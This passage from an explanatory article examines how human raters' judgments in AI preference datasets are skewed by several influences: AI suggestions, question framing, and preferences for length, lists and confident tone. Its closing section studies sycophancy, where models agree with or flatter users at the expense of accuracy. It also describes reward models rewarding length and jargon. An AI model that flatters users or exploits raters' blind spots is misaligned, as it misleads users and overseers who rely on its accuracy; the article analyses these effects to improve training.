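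The researchers placed these votes at random, so their influence would cancel when averaged over enough good and bad comments, but real first votes depend on content. If the first of five raters chooses a confident but false answer and the others can see that choice, several of them may repeat the mistake. The dataset would then record strong agreement among people who might have disagreed if working alone.

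### Suggested answers

A pre-filled answer is both a starting point and a recommendation. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019), in *Incentives in Surveys*, gave 864 people questions about their emotions, health and vocabulary, with an answer already filled in for about half of them. Pre-filling raised the share who chose that answer by roughly 8 percentage points. Payments designed to reward honesty reduced the effect on questions about emotions but not on the harder ones about health.

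Randomizing the order of the responses would cancel the effect if the software always pre-selected the left-hand one, but if an AI chose which response to pre-select, its mistakes would reach every rater who saw the pair.

Consider raters who judge independently and are right 70% of the time. An AI now suggests an answer for every pair and is wrong on 20% of them. Raters adopt the suggestion half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, as accurately as before. When the suggestion is right, each rater is right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of the time. When it is wrong, each rater is right 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time. Across all pairs, a rater's accuracy rises to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35% = 75%. Majority votes tell a different story:

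| Raters voting | Majority wrong without suggestions | Majority wrong with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% |
| 11 | 8% | 17% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 20% |

AI suggestions reduce errors for a single rater or a panel of three, make little difference for a panel of five, and increase errors for larger panels. As panels grow, the error rate falls to about 17%, then climbs toward the AI's own rate of 20% because larger panels repeat its mistakes more reliably. The suggestions raise the correlation between raters' errors from 0 to 0.21, so even a huge panel is equivalent to fewer than five independent raters.

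The comparison depends on how accurate the raters are. If each is right only 60% of the time unaided, suggestions reduce the error of a panel of eleven from 25% to 19%. Real raters also share biases even without AI suggestions, so large unaided panels would make more errors than the table shows.

When each pair gets only one judgment, the rise from 70% to 75% is simply an improvement if the AI's mistakes are random across pairs. But if the AI makes mistakes because it favours long answers, a reward model can learn to favour long answers too.

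### Experiments with AI suggestions

People often adopt suggestions when a question has no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to mark the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with five people per excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other participants saw those labels, majorities applied between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. All five people applied 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

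Participants felt more confident with suggestions, but they didn't work faster. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The experiment shows that agreement is a poor measure of quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion, but it can't show which set of labels was better, because the task is subjective. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels it had influenced, its apparent accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

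In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with right answers, which was to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants on screen that the figures came from an AI, but had planted the errors in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

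If five people checked each figure independently at those rates, a majority vote would catch 96% of the more obvious swapped digits but only 18% of the rule errors. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make participants noticeably more careful later.

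Suggestions can also make people more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their gain is consistent with the earlier arithmetic if they adopted the AI's answers about a third of the time. Adding the AI's explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

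*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared several kinds of help in a task closer to preference rating. People checked the accuracy of single sentences from Gemini's responses, concentrating on 280 about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, and people working alone on about 69%. Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% where it was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. The overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

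Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not detectably lower it where the AI was wrong. A likely reason is that raters who see only evidence still have to reach their own conclusion, and the evidence may be sound even when the AI has misread it.

The benefit also remained after pooling. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdicts where it was confident and people's majority votes elsewhere. The combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences when the voters had seen the evidence and 89.3% when they had not, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The two sets of votes came from different rounds of the study, so practice may explain some of the difference.

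With practice, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% by the last round. By then, the evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters who worked alone.

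## Framing: question wording, instructions and criteria

The question itself can sway raters, as can suggested answers. Every comparison has a frame (its wording, instructions and criterion), and a developer who uses the same frame for a whole dataset exposes every rater to the same influence.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance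 that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its consequences were the same.

The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect. Researchers disagree about whether the effect shows an error. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers. If people read the two versions differently, both groups may have answered sensibly. The same doubt applies to most experiments on wording, because they rely on someone's judgment that two wordings mean the same thing.

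### Why more raters don't help

A frame can change how much weight raters give to each difference between two responses. With the quality gap split into separate features, the error model becomes

log-odds of choosing A = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

As before, each x is a difference in one feature and each β is its weight, but here the weights depend on the frame.

Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, and B is one unit warmer. When the question is "Which response is more useful?", raters weight accuracy at 0.8 and warmth at 0.4. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so 60% choose it. When the question is "Which response would you rather receive?", the weights swap and only 40% choose A.

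With 100 votes, the measured share is typically about 5 percentage points away from the share that all such raters would produce on the same question. With 10,000 votes, it is about half a point away. But the 20-point gap between the two questions remains however many people vote. A majority vote of 101 raters would pick A 98% of the time under the first question and 2% of the time under the second.

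Position effects can cancel because the order varies from pair to pair. A frame that stays the same for every pair does not cancel, so a reward model learns the weights that the frame led raters to give each criterion. Wording that only makes raters more severe overall is an exception, because severity cancels within each pair.

A change in how raters weigh different qualities becomes an error when they understand the criterion differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different raters could take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. If guidelines lead all of a vendor's raters to the same misreading, their pooled judgments will precisely measure a different quality from the one the developer intended.

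Adding a definition may not fix this. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data*, report that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already know the term. They recommend putting any definition in the question itself. Examples remind people of cases they would otherwise forget, but if all the examples are common, people leave out rarer cases. If guidelines illustrate "harmful" only with threats and slurs, a rater might overlook a response that reveals someone's home address.

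### Choosing the better response or rejecting the worse one

Picking the better of two responses and rejecting the worse one should give the same result. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that the two tasks often give different results when one option has both stronger advantages and stronger drawbacks than the other.

In one of Shafir's problems, people decided a custody case between two divorcing parents. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. The second parent was chosen by 64% of people when asked who should get custody, and by 55% when asked who should be denied it. These figures add up to 119%, when consistent preferences would give 100%. In all eight of Shafir's problems, the total for the option with more pronounced strengths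 and weaknesses was between 110% and 125%.

Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting. Suppose a response has a brilliant insight worth 2 in log-odds and a serious mistake worth −2, while its rival has neither. If raters multiply strengths by 1.2 and weaknesses by 0.8 when choosing, the log-odds of choosing the mixed response are 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, and 69% choose it. If they swap the multipliers when rejecting, 69% reject it.

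Attempts to replicate Shafir's results have had inconsistent outcomes. The Many Labs 2 project repeated the custody problem in 2018 and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight problems to 1,026 people. Two problems showed effects like Shafir's, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, the mixed parent's total was 102%.

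Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the meaning of the descriptions had changed. People they surveyed now saw "average working hours" and a "reasonable rapport with the child" as clearly good, so the average parent was no longer neutral. The researchers wrote two versions with updated descriptions and tested each on more than 550 people. The mixed parent's totals were 128% and 119%.

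In 1997, Douglas Wedell proposed another explanation, that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection and so give all differences more weight when choosing. When people choose, a mixed option would then win by more if it is better overall and lose by more if it is worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this account, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) also defends it.

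Simple mistakes could produce a similar pattern, and Shafir and Cheek acknowledge that they play a significant part. Suppose a share p of people prefer the mixed option, and a share e of those who should name the option they reject name the one they like instead. Then

share choosing it + share rejecting it = 1 + e(2p − 1)

The percentages of people choosing and rejecting an option add up to more than 100% when the option is popular and less than 100% when it is unpopular. In the large replication, 82% chose the mixed option in one lottery problem and 31% rejected it, a total of 113%. For a mixed political candidate, the figures were 9% and 71%, a total of 80%. Error rates of 20% and 24% would be enough to explain these totals. But in the first of the new custody problems, 71% gave the mixed parent custody and 57% denied it, which would require an error rate of two-thirds. Those results are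 better evidence that people weighed the parents' qualities differently.

These experiments asked about parents, holidays and lotteries, so the size of any effect on raters of AI responses is unknown. Ambitious responses with a visible flaw would be the most affected, and might do better when raters are asked to "choose the better response" than when they are asked to "reject the worse one". Asking raters to reject a response may also produce more mistakes.

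### One labelling task in five versions

The layout of a task can change raters' answers even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Annotation Sensitivity* that such changes can affect a model trained on those answers. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which raters marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each version, three people labelled each of about 3,000 tweets.

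| Version | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: for each tweet, hate question, then offence question | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: for each tweet, offence question, then hate question | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate question for all tweets, then offence question for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offence question for all tweets, then hate question for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

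People applied both labels least often when the labels appeared on one screen. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest an explanation from survey research, where people facing a list tend to tick the first one or two options that fit and pay little attention to the rest, while separate questions make them consider each option. But people also tend to say "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever their content, so the higher rate with separate questions isn't necessarily more accurate.

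Question order also had an effect in versions D and E, where people marked more tweets as hateful or offensive when the question about that label came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired by the second batch of tweets.

The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each version and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For offensive language, the majority labels from version A agreed with those from the other four versions at about 0.65 on average, while those four agreed with one another at about 0.72. For the trained models, the averages were 0.71 and 0.88. The models agreed with one another more than the raters had, presumably because training on thousands of labels averaged out much of the noise, but the gap between version A and the rest grew from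 about 0.07 to 0.17.

This is what theory predicts when a frame affects everyone who sees it. However, the hate-speech models showed no comparable split, and the raters using version A may have been less willing to call anything offensive. In a preference dataset, this reluctance would apply to both responses and largely cancel. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the effects of a task's layout, but it doesn't show how much of those effects would survive in comparisons.

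A developer would have had little warning from accuracy scores. When Kern and colleagues tested the models on labels from all five versions, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes, ranged only from 77% to 80% for offensive language. Models also did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the others.

### Changing the question while values stay the same

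In most framing experiments, researchers don't know what people value, so they can't tell whether a new question changed people's values or only how they expressed them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) avoided this problem by teaching participants a scoring system. A vehicle on a grid lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

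Even with fixed scores, there are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. Partial return adds up the points earned along each path, while regret measures how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. The two can conflict, because a path may collect coins while heading away from the destination. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket may still be a bad decision.

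In the first experiment, some participants saw the partial return of each path and others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the measure. Each group contained about 40 people. Both groups' choices moved significantly toward the measure they saw.

Groups of ten people who learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback also followed that measure more closely than an untrained group did. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training on partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. The untrained group also already followed the regret measure fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

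In the experiment closest to ordinary rewording, groups of nine people saw one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly toward partial return. The question about decision-making moved them toward regret, but not significantly. Another experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither new question in that experiment significantly moved choices toward its intended measure, though one moved them toward a measure it was not designed to encourage.

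The evidence on wording is much weaker than the evidence on displays and training. The statistical tests treated individual judgments as the data, and each group had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have a large influence. Still, the results show that people can change their stated preferences without changing what they value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference between their measures to matter most in tasks with many steps. A coding agent, for example, might finish a job only because a reckless shortcut happened to work. A rater judging the outcome could prefer it to a careful agent that ran out of time, while a rater judging the decisions could prefer the careful agent. If the instructions don't specify which to judge, the wording of the question may determine which one raters judge.

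### Whether there is a preference to measure

Framing can distort a preference that a rater already holds, but some answers may have no settled preference behind them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference, an idea associated with Paul Slovic, is one a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

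A "don't know" button probably won't remove many non-attitudes. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a labelling experiment in which fewer than 3% of people used the button, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in PRISM, whose raters scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Similar items can deserve different ratings, so these figures are not error rates.

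In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were all identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, including an accurate answer about geocaching that one rater scored 89 one time and 15 another. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like inattention, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last case appeared to be a real but unsettled opinion.

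These 44 cases don't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The classification also depended partly on the type of content, so the finding that all inconsistent ratings of greetings were non-attitudes is partly circular. There may be other explanations for the inconsistency. For example, PRISM raters scored several models' responses to an opening prompt together, so the same greeting could have looked worse beside a livelier one.

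### When reworded prompts change the average

The PluriHarms data are more useful for judging what pooling can remove. Software found seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of them equivalent. For those three pairs, 16.7% of people gave the two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart.

| Pair of prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average rating of each version |
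|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the security and reactor prompts, but averaging largely removed the inconsistency only on the security prompts. There, some people rated the first version higher and others the second, so the averages differed by only about a point. On the reactor prompts, the differences were mostly in the same direction, so the averages differed by 15 points.

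Ghafouri and colleagues treat the reactor prompts as showing a framing effect, but the wordings may not be equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing the reaction, while the other mentions maximising power output, which could sound more like an operator's aim. A rater might reasonably find the first more worrying. They also gave two pairs of reworded prompts to 15 people and found a significant shift for one pair.

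All these figures come from ratings of single items. A rater who is 30 points more generous on one day than another could still rank two responses the same way on both days. Researchers would need to repeat the same comparisons with different wording to measure how often it reverses a preference.

### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters were more permissive. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent judgments tend to be more permissive, pooling them would not cancel that tendency.

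But this result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of prompts, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent. This measure did not require anyone to rate the same prompt twice.

A stable but lenient rater can score badly on this measure. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless and the other half share one harmful theme, split equally between mild and severe prompts. A strict rater gives every prompt in the theme 95 and the harmless ones 0, so the ratio is 0. A lenient rater gives the mild prompts 20, the severe ones 90 and the harmless ones 0, so the ratio is about 0.9. Both would repeat their ratings exactly if asked again. Some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may therefore come from the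 measure itself.

The finding that filtering out inconsistent raters "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts" is based on the same measure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from all raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

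Both figures show that the choice of raters matters when labels come from small panels, but not that the new labels were better. The filter favoured strict raters, who may or may not be right about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

### What swapped choices reveal about the original ones

In Wu's experiment, people were asked to justify a choice, but the page showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. This does not necessarily show that their original choices meant little.

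But the swap came after the choice, so it couldn't have affected it. An ordinary preference dataset would already have recorded the original click. A person could also choose a response for a good reason, forget its exact wording and trust that the page was showing the one they chose, since it had no A or B label and didn't show the other response.

AI models, with some manual checking, classified which response each of the 200 explanations described. Of these, 69 matched the response the person had originally chosen, 42 matched the swapped one and 71 were too vague to tell. In the remaining 18, the person noticed the swap. Many people therefore seem to have remembered what they liked about their original choice, even though they didn't object to the swap. Others accepted the substitute completely. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised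 the accuracy of a response they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet.

The experiment shows that asking raters to confirm or explain a choice is a poor way to check it. To test whether the choice was stable, researchers would have to show raters the same pair again, as the small three-day repeat study described earlier did.

Another of Wu's results is more informative about the original choices. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time. If both groups were equally likely to choose the favoured response, each would have chosen it about 67% of the time. That suggests weak preferences, but not random clicking. (Wu also corrupted labels deliberately, to see how reward models would respond.)

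### Weak preferences

An unstable choice can still contain information. If a person picks A on 75% of occasions, this corresponds to a quality gap of 1.1 in log-odds under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the occasional choice of B helps show how small the gap is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable, but they object to training on non-attitudes and responses to superficial wording in the same way.

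Non-attitudes, the answers raters give when they have no view, do limited harm if they are random, since random answers only shrink the measured gap. But as with near-ties, raters with no view may all pick the longer response, which creates a shared bias.

The case for using unstable choices also depends on which question wordings the dataset includes. Suppose every rater prefers A under three wordings of a question and B under a fourth. If all four are used equally often, A wins 75% of the time. But a developer who uses only the fourth will record a unanimous preference for B, no matter how many raters take part. Rotating the wordings would show that the preference depends on wording, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

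## Shared reactions to length, style, confidence and agreement, and flaws raters miss

If raters share a preference for some feature of the text, such as a bulleted list or a confident tone, they bring it to every comparison, and changing the order of the responses or the wording of the question doesn't remove it. A reward model learns from the same text, so it can learn the preference too. Raters can also miss the same flaws. If none of them recognises that a claim is false, the error doesn't affect their choices, however much it lowers the quality of the response.

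### Why swapping and voting don't help

Swapping the order of two responses reverses the sign of the position term, γs, in the error model. It doesn't change the quality gap, d, or βx, the effect of a difference x in some feature that shouldn't count toward quality.

In the earlier example, a better response lost to one 200 words longer because raters favored length. Counterbalancing removes almost all of the position effect, but the worse response still wins 57% of the time.

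Adding raters cancels differences in taste, though the measured gap between responses shrinks somewhat. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in log-odds, and only A has a list. If the list adds 1 to the log-odds for half of the raters and subtracts 1 for the other half, A wins 60% of the votes and the measured gap is 0.40. If the list adds 1 for every rater, the measured gap is 1.5 no matter how many people vote.

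Whether the error cancels across pairs depends on how the developer uses the comparisons. If two models use lists equally often, raters' liking for lists helps both about equally and won't decide which model wins more comparisons. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons can detect which responses contain lists. It predicts raters' choices best by scoring those responses higher, so it learns β along with d.

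Checks for consistency and agreement don't reveal this kind of liking. To estimate β, a researcher has to vary x and keep d fixed. Some studies compare responses with equal accuracy scores, some adjust statistically for other features, and some rewrite one response to change a single feature. The first two methods can leave unmeasured differences in quality, and a rewrite can change more than the researcher intended.

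### Length

A long answer looks like it took more effort, and a rater who can't check every claim can still see how many there are. Broukhim and colleagues found that length predicted ratings more strongly than order did. The coefficient for length was 4.9 points out of 100 for text and 3.5 for speech, probably for each standard deviation of length, while coming second added 2.6 points. If we convert the text figure as we did the position effect, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 57% of the time, a shift of 0.28 in log-odds. The effect may be weaker in speech because a reader can see at a glance which response is longer, whereas a listener has to listen to the whole response.

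Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that quality scores rose with length only until the responses became repetitive.

Neither result shows that raters reward length for its own sake. Longer responses often have more content, so part of the coefficient may belong in d. Separating the effects of length and content requires pairs of responses that say nearly the same thing at different lengths.

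### What people like and what preference models exaggerate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by having GPT-4o lengthen a response while changing nothing else, and then shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any traces of rewriting would appear in both. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores from four reward models.

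| Feature increased | Pairs in which most people preferred more of it | Pairs in which reward models preferred more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | about 90% | about 90% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less than people |

People usually rejected the longer version, while the reward models usually scored it higher. Most likely, people like the extra information and other qualities that tend to come with length, but dislike length that adds little. Longer responses in ordinary preference data tend to have those qualities, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Some apparent rater bias in the finished model may therefore have started as a sound preference that the model learned too crudely.

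Jargon fits the same explanation. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one response had any. Jargon won far less often when the other response had the same content in plain words. In ordinary data, jargon may be a sign of expertise, and the plain rewrites would have kept that expertise.

The figures may not generalize. The questions about length were single sentences in English, and people may want more detail on harder questions. Raters also had to justify their choices, which may have made them more critical of padding than someone clicking through hundreds of pairs. The researchers also note that a feature may be easier to notice when it is the main difference between two responses.

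The majority labels are noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among three raters as 100% for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote. Three people choosing by coin flip would average 75%. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement with the user, although the option to call a tie lowers these scores somewhat. Models and human majorities disagreed on 39.4% of pairs on average, and some of that disagreement must come from unreliable labels.

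The overall preference rates are more reliable. The longer version won only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner (34%), too few to be due to chance. Voting probably made raters' dislike of the longer versions look stronger than it was. If each rater had the same chance of choosing the longer version in every pair, a chance of about 39% would produce that 34% in a majority vote of three.

### Lists and other matters of style

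Raters' preference for lists is clearer. In the same sample of training data, when only one response in a pair had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and the preference was stronger when the content was nearly the same. Reward models matched people's preference for lists, so here the models seem to have learned what raters wanted.

Raters' preference for lists is hard to call an error. Putting a claim in a list doesn't make it false, nobody has shown that raters would change their choice after more thought, and the preference passes every consistency check. Someone looking for the third step of a recipe has good reason to want a list, while someone following an argument may lose the connections between its steps if they are listed. A reward model that gives every list a bonus will therefore misjudge responses to prompts that a list doesn't suit.

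Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much. It notes that length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than flattery. Statistical corrections for length and formatting are practical because a program can count words and bullet points.

In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where visitors have cast more than 250,000 votes between anonymous chatbots. They suspect that both the style of the answers and how quickly they appear affect votes, and consider these influences hard to separate from genuine preference. The text doesn't show how fast an answer appeared, but if the faster models write in a similar style, a reward model could learn to favour that style.

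### Confident tone

People often judge how much a speaker knows by how sure the speaker sounds. This works when people sound sure only of things they know, but a language model can write any claim in any tone.

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect by giving five models hidden instructions. One told them to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Paid raters checked the responses for false claims, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

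| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the responses grew more confident, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer. The raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious responses, about a fifth as many in the ordinary ones, and less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a lack of tools does not explain the gap.

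The researchers' figures are rough. Their 300 examples covered five kinds of instruction, about 60 of each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were studying. But chance probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between them and the raters.

Pooling may have widened that gap. The study collected about four judgments per response and recorded the most common one. If each rater had a 30% chance of noticing an error, and ties were split evenly, the pooled label would record the error only 22% of the time.

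Raters who miss a false claim because it sounds confident have made a factual error, but it is less clear that they are wrong to prefer confident responses overall. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its quality score, but they note that good responses may come across as more assertive. The cautious responses were also worse because models refused to answer 24% of the time when instructed to be cautious, compared with 3.5% without that instruction. Hedging doesn't help a reader who asks a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg. InstructGPT's developers rewarded humility, and the resulting model hedged on simple questions.

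A developer would want raters to reward confidence only when the claims are right. Raters who can't tell which claims are right can't do this, so their best guess is to reward confidence in general.

Asking raters about accuracy separately from overall quality doesn't fully remove bias. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false claims, yet raters marked them as less factual. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular qualities. A response's tone or relevance could therefore still bias separate accuracy ratings in a preference dataset.

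### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Raters may reward it because people enjoy agreement, or because a rater who holds a false belief will sincerely judge a correction to be wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also tended to favor the more truthful response.

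No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% is 0.24 in log-odds, somewhat larger than the rough estimate for position. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. But the regression could adjust only for features GPT-4 had labelled, so a response that matched the user's beliefs may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

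*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved from undeserved agreement by using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The grader matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples. The study applied the grader to Anthropic's data, to votes from Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture differing values in five countries.

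| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | More agreeable response's win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues focus on the difference between the first two columns, which is 10.6 points for Anthropic, 8.6 for Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. Anthropic and Arena have the same win rate in the last column. Anthropic's raters seem keener on agreement than Arena's voters when measured by the difference because Arena had more pairs whose responses agreed with the user equally.

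Much of the preference for agreement was justified. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the difference was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Arena's. Agreement with claims that the grader judged invalid is more worrying. For such claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Arena's data, 3.4 in Anthropic's and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the response that agreed less.

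How the data were collected may explain this. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they judge responses to their own opinions, whereas Anthropic asked workers to choose as if they had written the request. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses from different models, so the raters' role may not be the cause. The results also don't follow a simple pattern, since the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Arena and nearly vanished in Anthropic's data as the stakes of the user's claim rose.

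None of this evidence comes from comparisons in which the rest of the response was held fixed. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closer, and people in it chose the more agreeable rewrite only about half the time. The rewrites mostly added validation and echoed the user's language. But the raters were reading someone else's question, and flattery aimed at another person may do little to sway them.

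Endorsing a false claim is an error by the standard of fact, even if raters prefer it. The considered-view standard is harder to apply because people may not recognise flattery even on reflection. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A rater with that impression would have no reason to reverse a choice that favoured flattery.

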